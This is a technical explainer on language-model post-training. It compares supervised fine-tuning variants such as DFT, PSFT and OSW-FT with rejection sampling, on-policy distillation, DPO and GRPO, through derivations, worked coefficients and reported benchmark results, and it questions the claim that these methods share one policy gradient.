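Group methods set a response's gradient coefficient by comparing its reward with the rewards of other responses. SFT gives every demonstrated response a coefficient of 1, however well the model already handles the prompt. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) therefore describes SFT as a special case of the policy gradient, with a fixed dataset and an advantage that always equals 1. If this is more than a change of notation, reinforcement learning's tools for estimating advantages and limiting updates should improve SFT too.

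### A reward for exact copies

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own responses. Take one prompt $x$ with one demonstration $y^\star$, and let $\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]$ be 1 if $y$ is the demonstration and 0 otherwise. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x) &= \sum_y \mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
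&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigg[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\; \mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigg]
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is a policy gradient. The reward is 1 for a word-for-word copy of the demonstration and 0 for everything else, including a correct answer worded differently. The factor $1/\pi_\theta$ is an importance weight, which grows as the demonstration becomes less likely under the model.

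The same algebra works for a single token, given the demonstration's text before it. The table compares a demonstrated token of probability 0.5 with one of probability 0.01. The last two rows use a formula from *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) for the push on a token's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

| | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.01 |
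|---|---|---|
| Importance weight, 1/p | 2 | 100 |
| Gradient coefficient in SFT | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient without the importance weight, p | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Push on the logit in SFT, 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Push without the importance weight, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

SFT pushes the unlikely token about twice as hard as the likely one. Without the importance weight, it would push the unlikely token about 1/25 as hard.

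Wu and colleagues blame the inverse-probability weight for SFT's poor generalisation, arguing that it makes gradients very large and training unstable when demonstrations are unlikely. This overstates the problem. If the model had to sample a token with a probability of 1%, it would produce that token about once in a hundred attempts and the weight would then multiply its gradient by 100, which would be very noisy. But SFT takes the token from the dataset every time, with a coefficient of 1, so the gradient on its logit can never exceed 1 in magnitude. The derivation does show that SFT puts far more emphasis on unlikely tokens than a policy gradient with the same reward would.

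This reward comes from the form of the gradient, and nobody measured it, either. Other readings fit the same gradient equally well. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) counts the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ as part of the reward, while Zhu and colleagues treat the demonstrations as the sampled data and so have no such factor. The case for any of these readings therefore depends on whether the changes it suggests improve training.

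### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues' change is to cancel the importance weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. They call this Dynamic Fine-Tuning, or DFT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)} \sum_t \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})\big)\, \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})$$

As in CISPO, sg marks a factor that training treats as a constant. Since $\pi\,\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, DFT maximises the probability of each demonstrated token rather than its log-probability, which SFT maximises. The change takes one line of code and needs no reward model or sampling.

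The team trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

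DFT also helped with code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2 before fine-tuning, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT.

Liu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model's score depends heavily on the prompt template, so some of its improvement may be ability it already had. The gains on the Llama and DeepSeekMath models are smaller in points, but DFT still beat SFT on all of those models.

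A more awkward result for the theory is that its exact correction barely helped. The derivation is about whole responses, so this correction multiplies the loss by the probability of the whole demonstration, which is tiny. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. When Wu and colleagues tried this version on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the score stayed at 15.8, about where it began. The whole gain came from the token-level version, which they had adopted for numerical stability. That version is also further from reinforcement learning, because every token still follows a prefix from the demonstration rather than one the model wrote.

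### When the unlikely tokens are the lesson

Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a model can assign a demonstrated token low probability for two reasons. The token may supply knowledge the model has not learned, or the model may assign more probability to an equally good alternative, in which case the token is mostly noise. DFT reduces the token's weight in both cases.

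Wu and colleagues found that on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

Li, Qiu and colleagues made the most thorough test, using a loss equivalent to DFT. They measured how much probability models assigned to the demonstrated tokens before training, then compared how the losses performed on familiar and unfamiliar material. The unfamiliar material included puzzles in which the model must read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

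| Task and model | Average token probability before training | SFT | DFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | About 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | About 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

On the puzzles, DFT did worse than no training at all. It lowered the answers' similarity score against the correct ones from 44.9 to 10.2, while SFT raised it to 82.5. Given this pattern, developers can do a quick check of the average probability of the demonstrated tokens before choosing a loss.

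The same experiments are evidence against the reward explanation. Both losses belong to one family, $(1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$, which gives SFT as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and DFT at $\alpha = 1$. If DFT worked because it restores the correct policy gradient, $\alpha = 1$ should work better than other values. But larger values did about as well on mathematics, and the best value tested on the puzzles was 0.1, the closest to SFT. A simple rule that ignores every token with probability below 0.2, and was not derived from a reward, scored 38.2 on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly above DFT. A simpler explanation is that unlikely tokens in mathematics solutions are mostly noise to a model that is already good at mathematics.

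DFT can also fail on fairly ordinary material. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 recorded attempts to repair software. Before this training, the model solved 54 of 89 test problems within three attempts. SFT raised this to 59, and DFT lowered it to 40. In a typical example, the tokens DFT weighted most were filler words and fixed formatting, while many of the low-probability tokens expressed the agent's decisions. Wu and colleagues had seen roughly the reverse in mathematics, where the tokens DFT left least likely were mainly connecting words and punctuation.

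DFT's weights also change as the model trains. A token that starts with probability 0.5 becomes more likely, so its weight rises, while the weight of one that starts at 0.01 stays low. *PriFT* (2026) found that this feedback moves the model further from its pretrained predictions than SFT does, and recommends taking the weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports the same drift, though it also proves that DFT's objective is a tighter lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective than SFT's.

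### Clipping and baselines for demonstrations

In Proximal SFT (PSFT), Zhu and colleagues apply PPO's clipped objective to demonstrated tokens, with every advantage set to 1. They use the same upper limit as DAPO, 1.28, so a token loses its gradient once its probability is 28% higher than under the old policy, until training updates that policy. Clipping limits how far each token's probability moves, but it doesn't reduce the initial push on unlikely tokens, because PSFT's first step is the same as SFT's.

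On mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored slightly lower after PSFT (35.9) than after SFT (36.8). But PSFT did less damage to the model's other abilities and was a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which raised the scores to 41.8 for PSFT and 40.5 for SFT. The risk with PSFT is that the model learns too little. In Li, Liang and colleagues' software experiment, one model solved 53 problems after PSFT, one fewer than before training. Another, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, solved 12 after PSFT, compared with 18 before training and 31 after SFT.

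Group Fine-Tuning (GFT) calculates a demonstration's advantage relative to a group of answers to the same problem. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) use groups of eight answers: one demonstration, three from a larger model and four from the model in training. They standardise the rewards as GRPO does. If the demonstration and the larger model's answers are right and the other four are wrong, the right answers each get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. As in GRPO, a group whose answers are all right has no effect, so its demonstration doesn't contribute to training. But a GFT group can't be entirely wrong as long as the demonstration is correct. For tokens below a probability threshold, GFT reduces the weight in the same way as DFT.

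The group mean no longer estimates the policy's average reward, because half the answers don't come from the policy. In the example, the policy's average reward is 0, but the baseline, which is the group mean, is 0.5. The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged doesn't cover this case, so GFT's advantage contrasts good and bad answers more than it estimates the quantity in the policy gradient theorem.

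GFT worked well on some models. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it reached 70.5% on MATH, ahead of GRPO at 66.0%, DFT at 64.4% and SFT at 60.7%, though GFT and GRPO trained on 10,000 problems and DFT and SFT on 100,000. With DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, GFT scored 44.8%, below SFT's 46.5%.

In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (OSW-FT; Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the model imitates only the demonstration, and a baseline determines how strongly. A correct demonstration has a reward of 1. If the model currently solves the problem with probability $p$, the best baseline is $p$, so the demonstration's advantage is $1-p$. OSW-FT samples two answers from the model, estimates $p$ as the fraction that are correct, $\hat p$, and multiplies the SFT loss by $1-\hat p$. The weight is 1 if both answers are wrong, 0.5 if one is right and 0 if both are right.

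The team trained three Qwen3 base models on 10,000 multiple-choice questions with solutions from a much larger model. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH benchmark. GRPO sampled eight answers per question.

| Model | Before training | SFT | OSW-FT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 71.4 |

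OSW-FT matched or beat SFT at every size, but it beat GRPO only on the largest model. A control replaced OSW-FT's weights with random weights that had the same average. On the smallest model, this lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 20.7% to 15.2%. The benefit therefore came from matching the weights to the problems, not just from taking smaller steps.

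OSW-FT and DFT are both presented as derived from the policy gradient, but they weight difficult material in opposite ways. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the policy gradient gives correct answers a total weight of $p(1-p)$, because they occur with probability $p$ and have an advantage of $1-p$. OSW-FT replaces the first $p$ with 1, since the dataset always supplies a correct answer, and keeps the baseline, leaving a weight of $1-p$. Wen and colleagues admit that this substitution is "not an algebraic identity". DFT keeps a factor of $p$, measured on each token, and has no baseline. OSW-FT therefore gives full weight to a demonstration for a problem that the model never solves, while DFT gives almost no weight to the tokens in it that the model would never have written.

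### Rejection sampling fine-tuning

The importance weight disappears if the model writes the demonstrations itself. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, or RFT, samples answers, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. At the first step, the average gradient is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad R(x,y) \in \{0, 1\}$$

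which is REINFORCE with a right-or-wrong reward and no baseline. Wrong answers have a coefficient of zero, so the model never receives a direct push away from them. After the first step, the answers gradually become out of date unless the developer samples again.

Wu and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 100,000 mathematics questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept about 140,000 correct ones. The table compares training methods on the same five benchmarks as before.

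| Method | Training data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | 18.0 |
| DPO | Pairs of the model's own answers | 23.2 |
| RFT | The model's own correct answers | 24.0 |
| PPO | Fresh samples | 28.7 |
| DFT | Demonstrations | 31.6 |
| GRPO | Fresh samples, four per question | 32.0 |
| DFT | The model's own correct answers | 35.4 |

The last row is the best result, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory behind DFT. The answers came from the model, so at the start of training there was no importance weight to cancel. RFT was already following the policy gradient, and multiplying by the token's probability moved it away from that gradient, yet the score rose by 11 points.

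DFT may help here by making the model more decisive. Suppose a model trains on tokens $a$ sampled from its own distribution, with no check for correctness. SFT's average update is zero, by the same argument that makes a baseline harmless. DFT's average update is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)^2$$

The sum of squared probabilities is largest when one token has all the probability, so DFT concentrates the distribution even when the data contain no new information. Wu and colleagues tested their models by sampling from the unmodified probabilities, where a more concentrated distribution leads to fewer stray errors. They found that DFT left more tokens with very high or very low probabilities than SFT did, which fits this account. Testing the models by always picking the most likely token would show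 how much of the gain remains.

### On-policy distillation

RFT gives every token in a correct answer the same coefficient. On-policy distillation replaces the checker with a stronger model, the teacher, which scores each token of the student's own answer. In what *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) calls the most common implementation, the student writes an answer, both models compute the probability of each token in it, and the token's advantage is

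$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The advantage is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Suppose the student is split evenly between two next tokens, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The advantages are +0.59 and −1.61, so training raises the probability of one token and lowers the other until the two models agree and both advantages reach zero. The average advantage is −0.51, which is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Distillation therefore maximises the usual penalised objective with the reward removed and the teacher as the reference model.

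A 1,000-token answer gives the student 1,000 separate scores, whereas GRPO with a checker gives it one. However, the standard version credits each token only with its own score. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) explains that the calculation treats the sampled text as fixed, so it ignores how a token affects the scores of later ones. A token that the teacher scores highly can still lead the student into a passage that it handles badly.

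Implementations also differ in how many tokens the teacher scores at each position. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes an exact version that compares the two models over the whole vocabulary and a compromise that compares only the student's most likely tokens. The exact version takes a lot of computation. Scoring only the sampled token takes the least, but it is the noisiest option.

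*On-Policy Distillation*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, replicated an earlier result from the Qwen3 team, in which distillation matched reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute. The saving depends on already having a good teacher, and a high-scoring one may not be enough. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must be able to do something the student hasn't already met in training. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* adds that the teacher's guidance gets worse later in the student's answer.

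DFT gives unlikely tokens less weight, but evidence from on-policy distillation favours giving them more. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that tokens with a low probability under the student account for a disproportionate share of the update. Giving them still more weight improved several mathematics scores for two sizes of Qwen3. In distillation, the teacher's probability indicates whether an unlikely token was a good choice, whereas DFT uses only the probability from the model being trained.

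## The claim that the methods share one gradient

SFT, DPO, GRPO and distillation all multiply the gradient of a log-probability by some number, and several researchers have concluded that they are one algorithm with different settings. In the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, Shao and colleagues describe SFT, rejection sampling, DPO and PPO as direct or simplified forms of reinforcement learning. A year later, Lv, Zuo and colleagues went further in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, calling SFT and reinforcement learning "instances of a single optimization process". In *From REINFORCE to Dr. GRPO*, Lan uses the policy gradient theorem to relate only the reinforcement learning algorithms to one another.

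Lan's version is the easiest to accept, since REINFORCE, RLOO and PPO all estimate the same policy gradient. The wider claim also has to cover SFT, which has no explicit reward, and DPO, which learns from comparisons.

### Data source, reward function and coefficient

Shao and colleagues write the gradient of every method as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\bigg[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} c_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigg]$$

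A method then consists of three choices: the data source $\mathcal{D}$, the reward function, and the algorithm that turns rewards into the gradient coefficient $c_t$. SFT takes its data from demonstrators, treats the selection of that data as the reward, and sets every coefficient to 1. RFT samples answers from the starting model, checks them with a rule, and sets the coefficient to 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. GRPO samples from the current policy and uses the group-normalised reward.

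Writing methods this way can expose differences that their losses hide. GRPO's coefficient, including its KL penalty, is $A_i + \beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$, whereas PPO's penalty enters as $-\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy's probability has fallen to 0.01. At $\beta = 0.04$, the value in DeepSeekMath, GRPO's penalty adds 1.96 to the coefficient and PPO's adds 0.16. The average effect differs too. For a given context, GRPO's penalty contributes

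$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} - 1\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

times $\beta$. The right-hand side is the gradient of SFT on tokens sampled from the reference model. GRPO's penalty therefore works as a small dose of imitation, while PPO's follows the KL divergence in the standard objective.

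### The four parts of the unified estimator

Lv and colleagues divide the coefficient itself into parts. Their Unified Policy Gradient Estimator is

$$\mathbf{1}_{\text{stable}} \cdot \frac{1}{\pi_d} \cdot \hat A \cdot \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$$

The first factor is a mask, such as PPO's clipping, that removes some tokens from the update. The second is $1/\pi_d$, where $\pi_d$ is a probability that the paper calls the reference policy, although it is usually not the frozen reference model. The third is the advantage estimate $\hat A$, and the fourth is the gradient of the probability, $\nabla \pi_\theta$, which is the same for every method. Because $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the coefficient on the log-probability gradient is the mask times $(\pi_\theta/\pi_d)\,\hat A$.

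If a token has an advantage of 0.75 and its probability has risen from 0.10 when the policy generated it to 0.11 now, its coefficient in PPO and GRPO is (0.11 / 0.10) × 0.75 = 0.825, because both methods divide the current probability by the old one. The mask sets this coefficient to zero once the probability passes 0.12. SFT divides the current probability by itself and sets the advantage to 1, so its coefficient is always 1.

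LUFFY and SRFT, two methods that add demonstrations to GRPO's groups, set $\pi_d$ to 1 for the demonstrations because the demonstrator's probability of writing them is unknown. Before LUFFY's extra reweighting, the same token would get a weight of 0.11 × 0.75, or about 0.08. If the advantage were 1, the weight would be the token's own probability, exactly as in DFT.

### What each method does to a right and a wrong answer

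The table gives the coefficients before any division by length. The rows for the group methods and OSW-FT use a prompt that the policy answers correctly a quarter of the time, with two correct answers in a group of eight. The DPO rows use $\beta = 0.1$ and treat the correct answer as the preferred one. The PPO row uses the earlier three-token response and a failed response, both with value predictions of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4.

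| Method | Source of the answers | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrator | +1 | Not in the data |
| DFT | Demonstrator | Each token's probability | Not in the data |
| OSW-FT | Demonstrator | +0.75 on average | Not in the data |
| RFT | Starting model | +1 | 0 |
| DPO, first step | Fixed dataset | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| DPO, implicit rewards 2 apart | Fixed dataset | +0.012 | −0.012 |
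| RLOO | Current policy | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| Dr. GRPO | Current policy | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | Current policy | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | Current policy | +0.5, +0.3, +0.6 | −0.5, −0.7, −0.4 |

The overall size of a row matters little, because developers choose a learning rate to suit the method and common optimisers rescale the gradient. So it hardly matters that Shao and colleagues leave the factor $\beta$ out of DPO's coefficient. They do make a real change by averaging over tokens, whereas standard DPO sums the log-probabilities of the whole response.

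The true advantages for this prompt are +0.75 and −0.25. Dr. GRPO matches them here, RLOO matches them on average over many groups, and GRPO multiplies them by a number that varies between prompts. PPO makes a separate estimate for each token. So the claim that methods differ in how they estimate the advantage is fairly accurate for these four.

The shared gradient describes SFT and DPO less well. SFT's coefficient of 1 equals the advantage of a correct answer only when the policy never solves the problem. OSW-FT fixes this by using one minus the success rate as the coefficient. DPO's coefficients for the preferred and rejected answers are always equal and opposite, however often the policy answers correctly.

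### GRPO with two answers, and DPO

DPO looks much closer to GRPO when the group has only two answers. If one is right and the other wrong, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Writing $u_+$ and $u_-$ for the log-probability gradients of the two answers, the first steps are

$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_+ - u_-), \qquad g_{\text{DPO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\,(u_+ - u_-)$$

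The DPO and GRPO gradients point in exactly the same direction, and at $\beta = 0.1$ DPO's is a tenth as long. GRPO's penalty adds nothing to the gradient on the first step if the policy still equals the reference model. The directions match only without GRPO's division by length, because that division would give the shorter answer's gradient more weight.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a theorem that extends the result to larger groups. The theorem relies on what is in effect Bay and Yearick's standard-deviation identity, in which GRPO's update is a positive number times the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong answers. If two of eight answers are right, that difference equals the average gradient difference across all 12 right-wrong pairs, and DPO on those pairs would initially weight them equally.

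The theorem describes GRPO and DPO as equivalent up to positive weighting, but this doesn't guarantee that they move the parameters in the same direction. Suppose two pairs have gradient differences of (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Weights of 1 and 0.1 give a total of (0.9, 1.1), while weights of 0.1 and 1 give (−0.9, 1.1). The two totals move the first parameter in opposite directions, even though all the weights are positive.

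After the first step, the two methods weight pairs differently. DPO returns to the same pair and gives it less weight as the gap between the implicit rewards grows. GRPO draws a new pair, which gets full weight if it is mixed, with one correct answer and one incorrect, and no weight otherwise. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed pair is $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% at $p = 0.5$, 18% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.99. Both methods therefore train less on what the policy has already learned, DPO because the pair's weight falls and GRPO because mixed pairs become rarer.

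Multiplying the chance of a mixed pair by its average update gives

$$2p(1-p) \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p(1-p)} = \nabla_\theta p$$

So GRPO with two answers per prompt maximises the success rate itself, and is identical to RLOO with two answers. With larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation again weights some prompts more than others. Adding answers to the group therefore changes GRPO's objective slightly as well as reducing the noise.

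DPO and GRPO also differ in how they treat pairs in which both answers deserve the same reward. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, where DPO made models refuse fewer unsafe requests, most pairs consisted of two refusals. A checker that scored refusals 1 and compliance 0 would have given both refusals the same reward, so GRPO would have skipped those pairs.

### It takes two

*It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, a 2025 workshop paper by Wu, Ma and colleagues, tested GRPO with two answers per prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that this version matched GRPO with sixteen. The guide's explanation is that GRPO works by contrasting good answers with bad ones, and that a precise estimate of the average reward adds little.

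If that is right, it counts against the idea that the accuracy of the advantage estimate separates the methods. But a baseline taken from a single other answer is noisy for any one prompt and correct on average, so two answers may instead be enough because the errors cancel across the many prompts in a batch.

Sampling two answers instead of sixteen cuts generation by a factor of eight. The guide puts generation at 60% of training time and the overall speed-up at about fourfold. Faster generation alone would speed up training by a factor of only 1/(0.4 + 0.6/8), or about 2.1, so the rest would have to come from computing gradients on fewer answers.

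The guide recommends larger groups for hard prompts. When the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a pair of answers has a 9.5% chance of being mixed, meaning that it contains both correct and incorrect answers, while a group of sixteen has a 56% chance. However, using the same sixteen answers as pairs on eight such prompts would yield 0.76 mixed pairs on average, so a developer with enough prompts could make up for much of the loss from smaller groups by using more prompts.

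Yan, Schwing and Wang, in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, describe the equivalence as a link specifically to online DPO, in which the current policy generates the pairs. Most developers who choose DPO do so to avoid sampling during training, which online DPO requires.

### Why almost any loss fits the form

The shared form is less informative than it looks. If a loss depends on the model only through the log-probabilities of the tokens in its data, the chain rule gives

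$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The first factor is a gradient coefficient, up to a sign. A method that assigned coefficients at random would fit the shared gradient formula as well as PPO does. The claim is informative only if the coefficients estimate a common quantity, and the natural candidate is the advantage.

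DPO is the hardest case, and Lv and colleagues leave it out of their main table of methods. Yan, Schwing and Wang add a row for it, in which the advantage is $\pm\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. They interpret the positive half as weighted SFT and the negative half as REINFORCE with a negative reward.

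The claimed gradient is correct, but the coefficient on each answer isn't an advantage in the usual sense. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.8 to an answer with a reward of 1, and 0.1 each to answers with rewards of 0.5 and 0. Its average reward is 0.85, so the two weaker answers have advantages of −0.35 and −0.85, and a policy gradient makes both less likely. If the dataset compares only those two, DPO's first step has a positive coefficient on the better one, even though its advantage is negative.

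DPO recovers only differences between rewards, so it treats a pair with rewards of 0.5 and 0 the same as one with rewards of 1 and 0.5. It can still find the best policy if the comparisons link all the relevant answers, but a single pair doesn't show whether either answer is better than what the policy usually writes.

Yan, Schwing and Wang's own method, FEST, always treats a demonstration as preferred and the model's fresh answer as rejected. The fresh answer therefore has a negative "advantage" even when it is correct, though FEST can use a separate value of $\beta$ to weaken the push against correct answers.

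### Where the demonstrator's probabilities went

For SFT, Lv and colleagues offer a derivation. They begin with what they call the common objective, which rewards success and penalises distance from a demonstrator $\pi_E$:

$$J_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \mu\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term gives the policy gradient. The second gives $\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, which is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\mu$. To combine the terms, the paper rewrites the second as an average over the policy's own answers, which requires weighting each one by $\pi_E/\pi_\theta$. It calls the resulting multiplier of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, $r + \mu\,\pi_E/\pi_\theta$, the unified advantage.

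The algebra is correct, but the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the policy's corrects for who wrote the data and doesn't measure quality. Suppose two answers are both right, the policy writes each half the time, and the demonstrator writes them 90% and 10% of the time. Both answers have a true advantage of zero, but their ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, so SFT moves the policy towards the first. Lv and colleagues' table of methods averages over the demonstrations instead, which makes SFT's advantage 1. This part of the unity comes from how "advantage" is defined, since the same method gets a different value depending on whose answers are averaged.

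Lv and colleagues also argue that SFT and reinforcement learning have no intrinsic conflict, but whether they conflict depends on the demonstrator. Suppose a problem has one right answer and one wrong one, the policy is right 95% of the time and the demonstrator is right 90% of the time. The slope of the average reward with respect to the success rate is +1, so reinforcement learning pushes the success rate up. The slope of SFT's objective is 0.9/0.95 − 0.1/0.05, or about −1.05, so SFT pushes it down. Adding the two objectives together doesn't remove this conflict.

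Even among methods with a true advantage, the coefficient can change the objective, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. *Towards a Unified View* presents such choices as trade-offs between bias and variance in estimating one gradient. That is a fair description of clipping or a learned baseline, but it is misleading for a factor like GRPO's, which remains however many answers the policy samples.

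### Changing the parts in DeepSeekMath

A more practical defence of the scheme is that it helps researchers decide what to vary. Shao and colleagues used it this way with a 1.3-billion-parameter version of their instruction-tuned model, which they scored on two benchmarks.

The first comparison, between ordinary RFT and online RFT, changed only the data source. Ordinary RFT trains on correct answers from the starting model, while online RFT takes them from the current policy. The two performed about equally early in training, but online RFT did clearly better later, as one would expect if the starting model's answers become less relevant as the policy changes.

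Next they compared online RFT with GRPO, which did better still. They attribute the improvement to GRPO's coefficients, which vary with the reward and can be negative. But GRPO's rewards came from a learned model and online RFT's came from a rule, so two of the three parts changed at once. The same problem affects their finding that scoring each step of a solution worked better than scoring only the outcome, because step scores need a different reward model.

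They also tried updating the reward function with the 7-billion-parameter model. They retrained the reward model on the policy's new answers, mixed in 10% of the old data, and made the current policy the new reference model. This improved results significantly, mostly in the first of two rounds, but it again changed more than one thing. Only the first of these comparisons isolates one part of the scheme, and in it performance changed while the coefficient stayed the same.

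### Hybrid Post-Training

Lv and colleagues based a method, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), on their derivation. HPT samples eight answers to each question and uses the success rate to choose a loss. If the rate is above a threshold, HPT trains on the eight answers with a group method. Otherwise, it runs SFT on a demonstration. The threshold was 2/8 for Llama. For the Qwen models it was zero, so HPT used SFT only when all eight answers were wrong.

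The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The team took the Llama baselines from the LUFFY paper.

| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | LUFFY | HPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.3 | 44.5 | 43.1 | 46.5 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 | Not tested | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 5.9 | 9.6 | Not tested | 13.2 | 18.2 |

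HPT performs best on every model. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with HPT solved 58 problems that the GRPO version missed, while the GRPO version solved 15 that the HPT version missed. Nearly half of the 58 were at the highest difficulty level.

This is good evidence for combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning, but it hardly tests the derivation. The common objective has a constant $\mu$, while HPT turns SFT on and off for each question. With a threshold of zero, HPT applies SFT only where every GRPO advantage is zero, so the two losses never both contribute to the gradient on the same question. Anyone who knew that GRPO gets no gradient from a group of answers with equal rewards could have proposed this rule without a unified gradient. Raising the threshold from zero to 1/8, which applies SFT to more questions, lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average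 score from 41.9 to 38.7.

In another experiment, they replaced the SFT loss with an off-policy reinforcement learning loss on the same demonstrations, and the average fell by nearly four points, to 38.1. In their framework, both losses estimate the same gradient, so the drop means that the choice of estimate matters a good deal.

The two sources of data also had different effects on the chance that a model would get at least one answer right in many attempts. Shao and colleagues had found that GRPO made a majority vote over several answers more accurate but didn't raise this chance. Lv and colleagues measured it for up to 1,024 attempts. Methods that included SFT beat GRPO alone at large numbers of attempts, and HPT did best overall. Lv and colleagues suggest that demonstrations add knowledge from outside the model's own distribution. If the policy never writes the relevant answers, changing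 the coefficients can't supply that knowledge.

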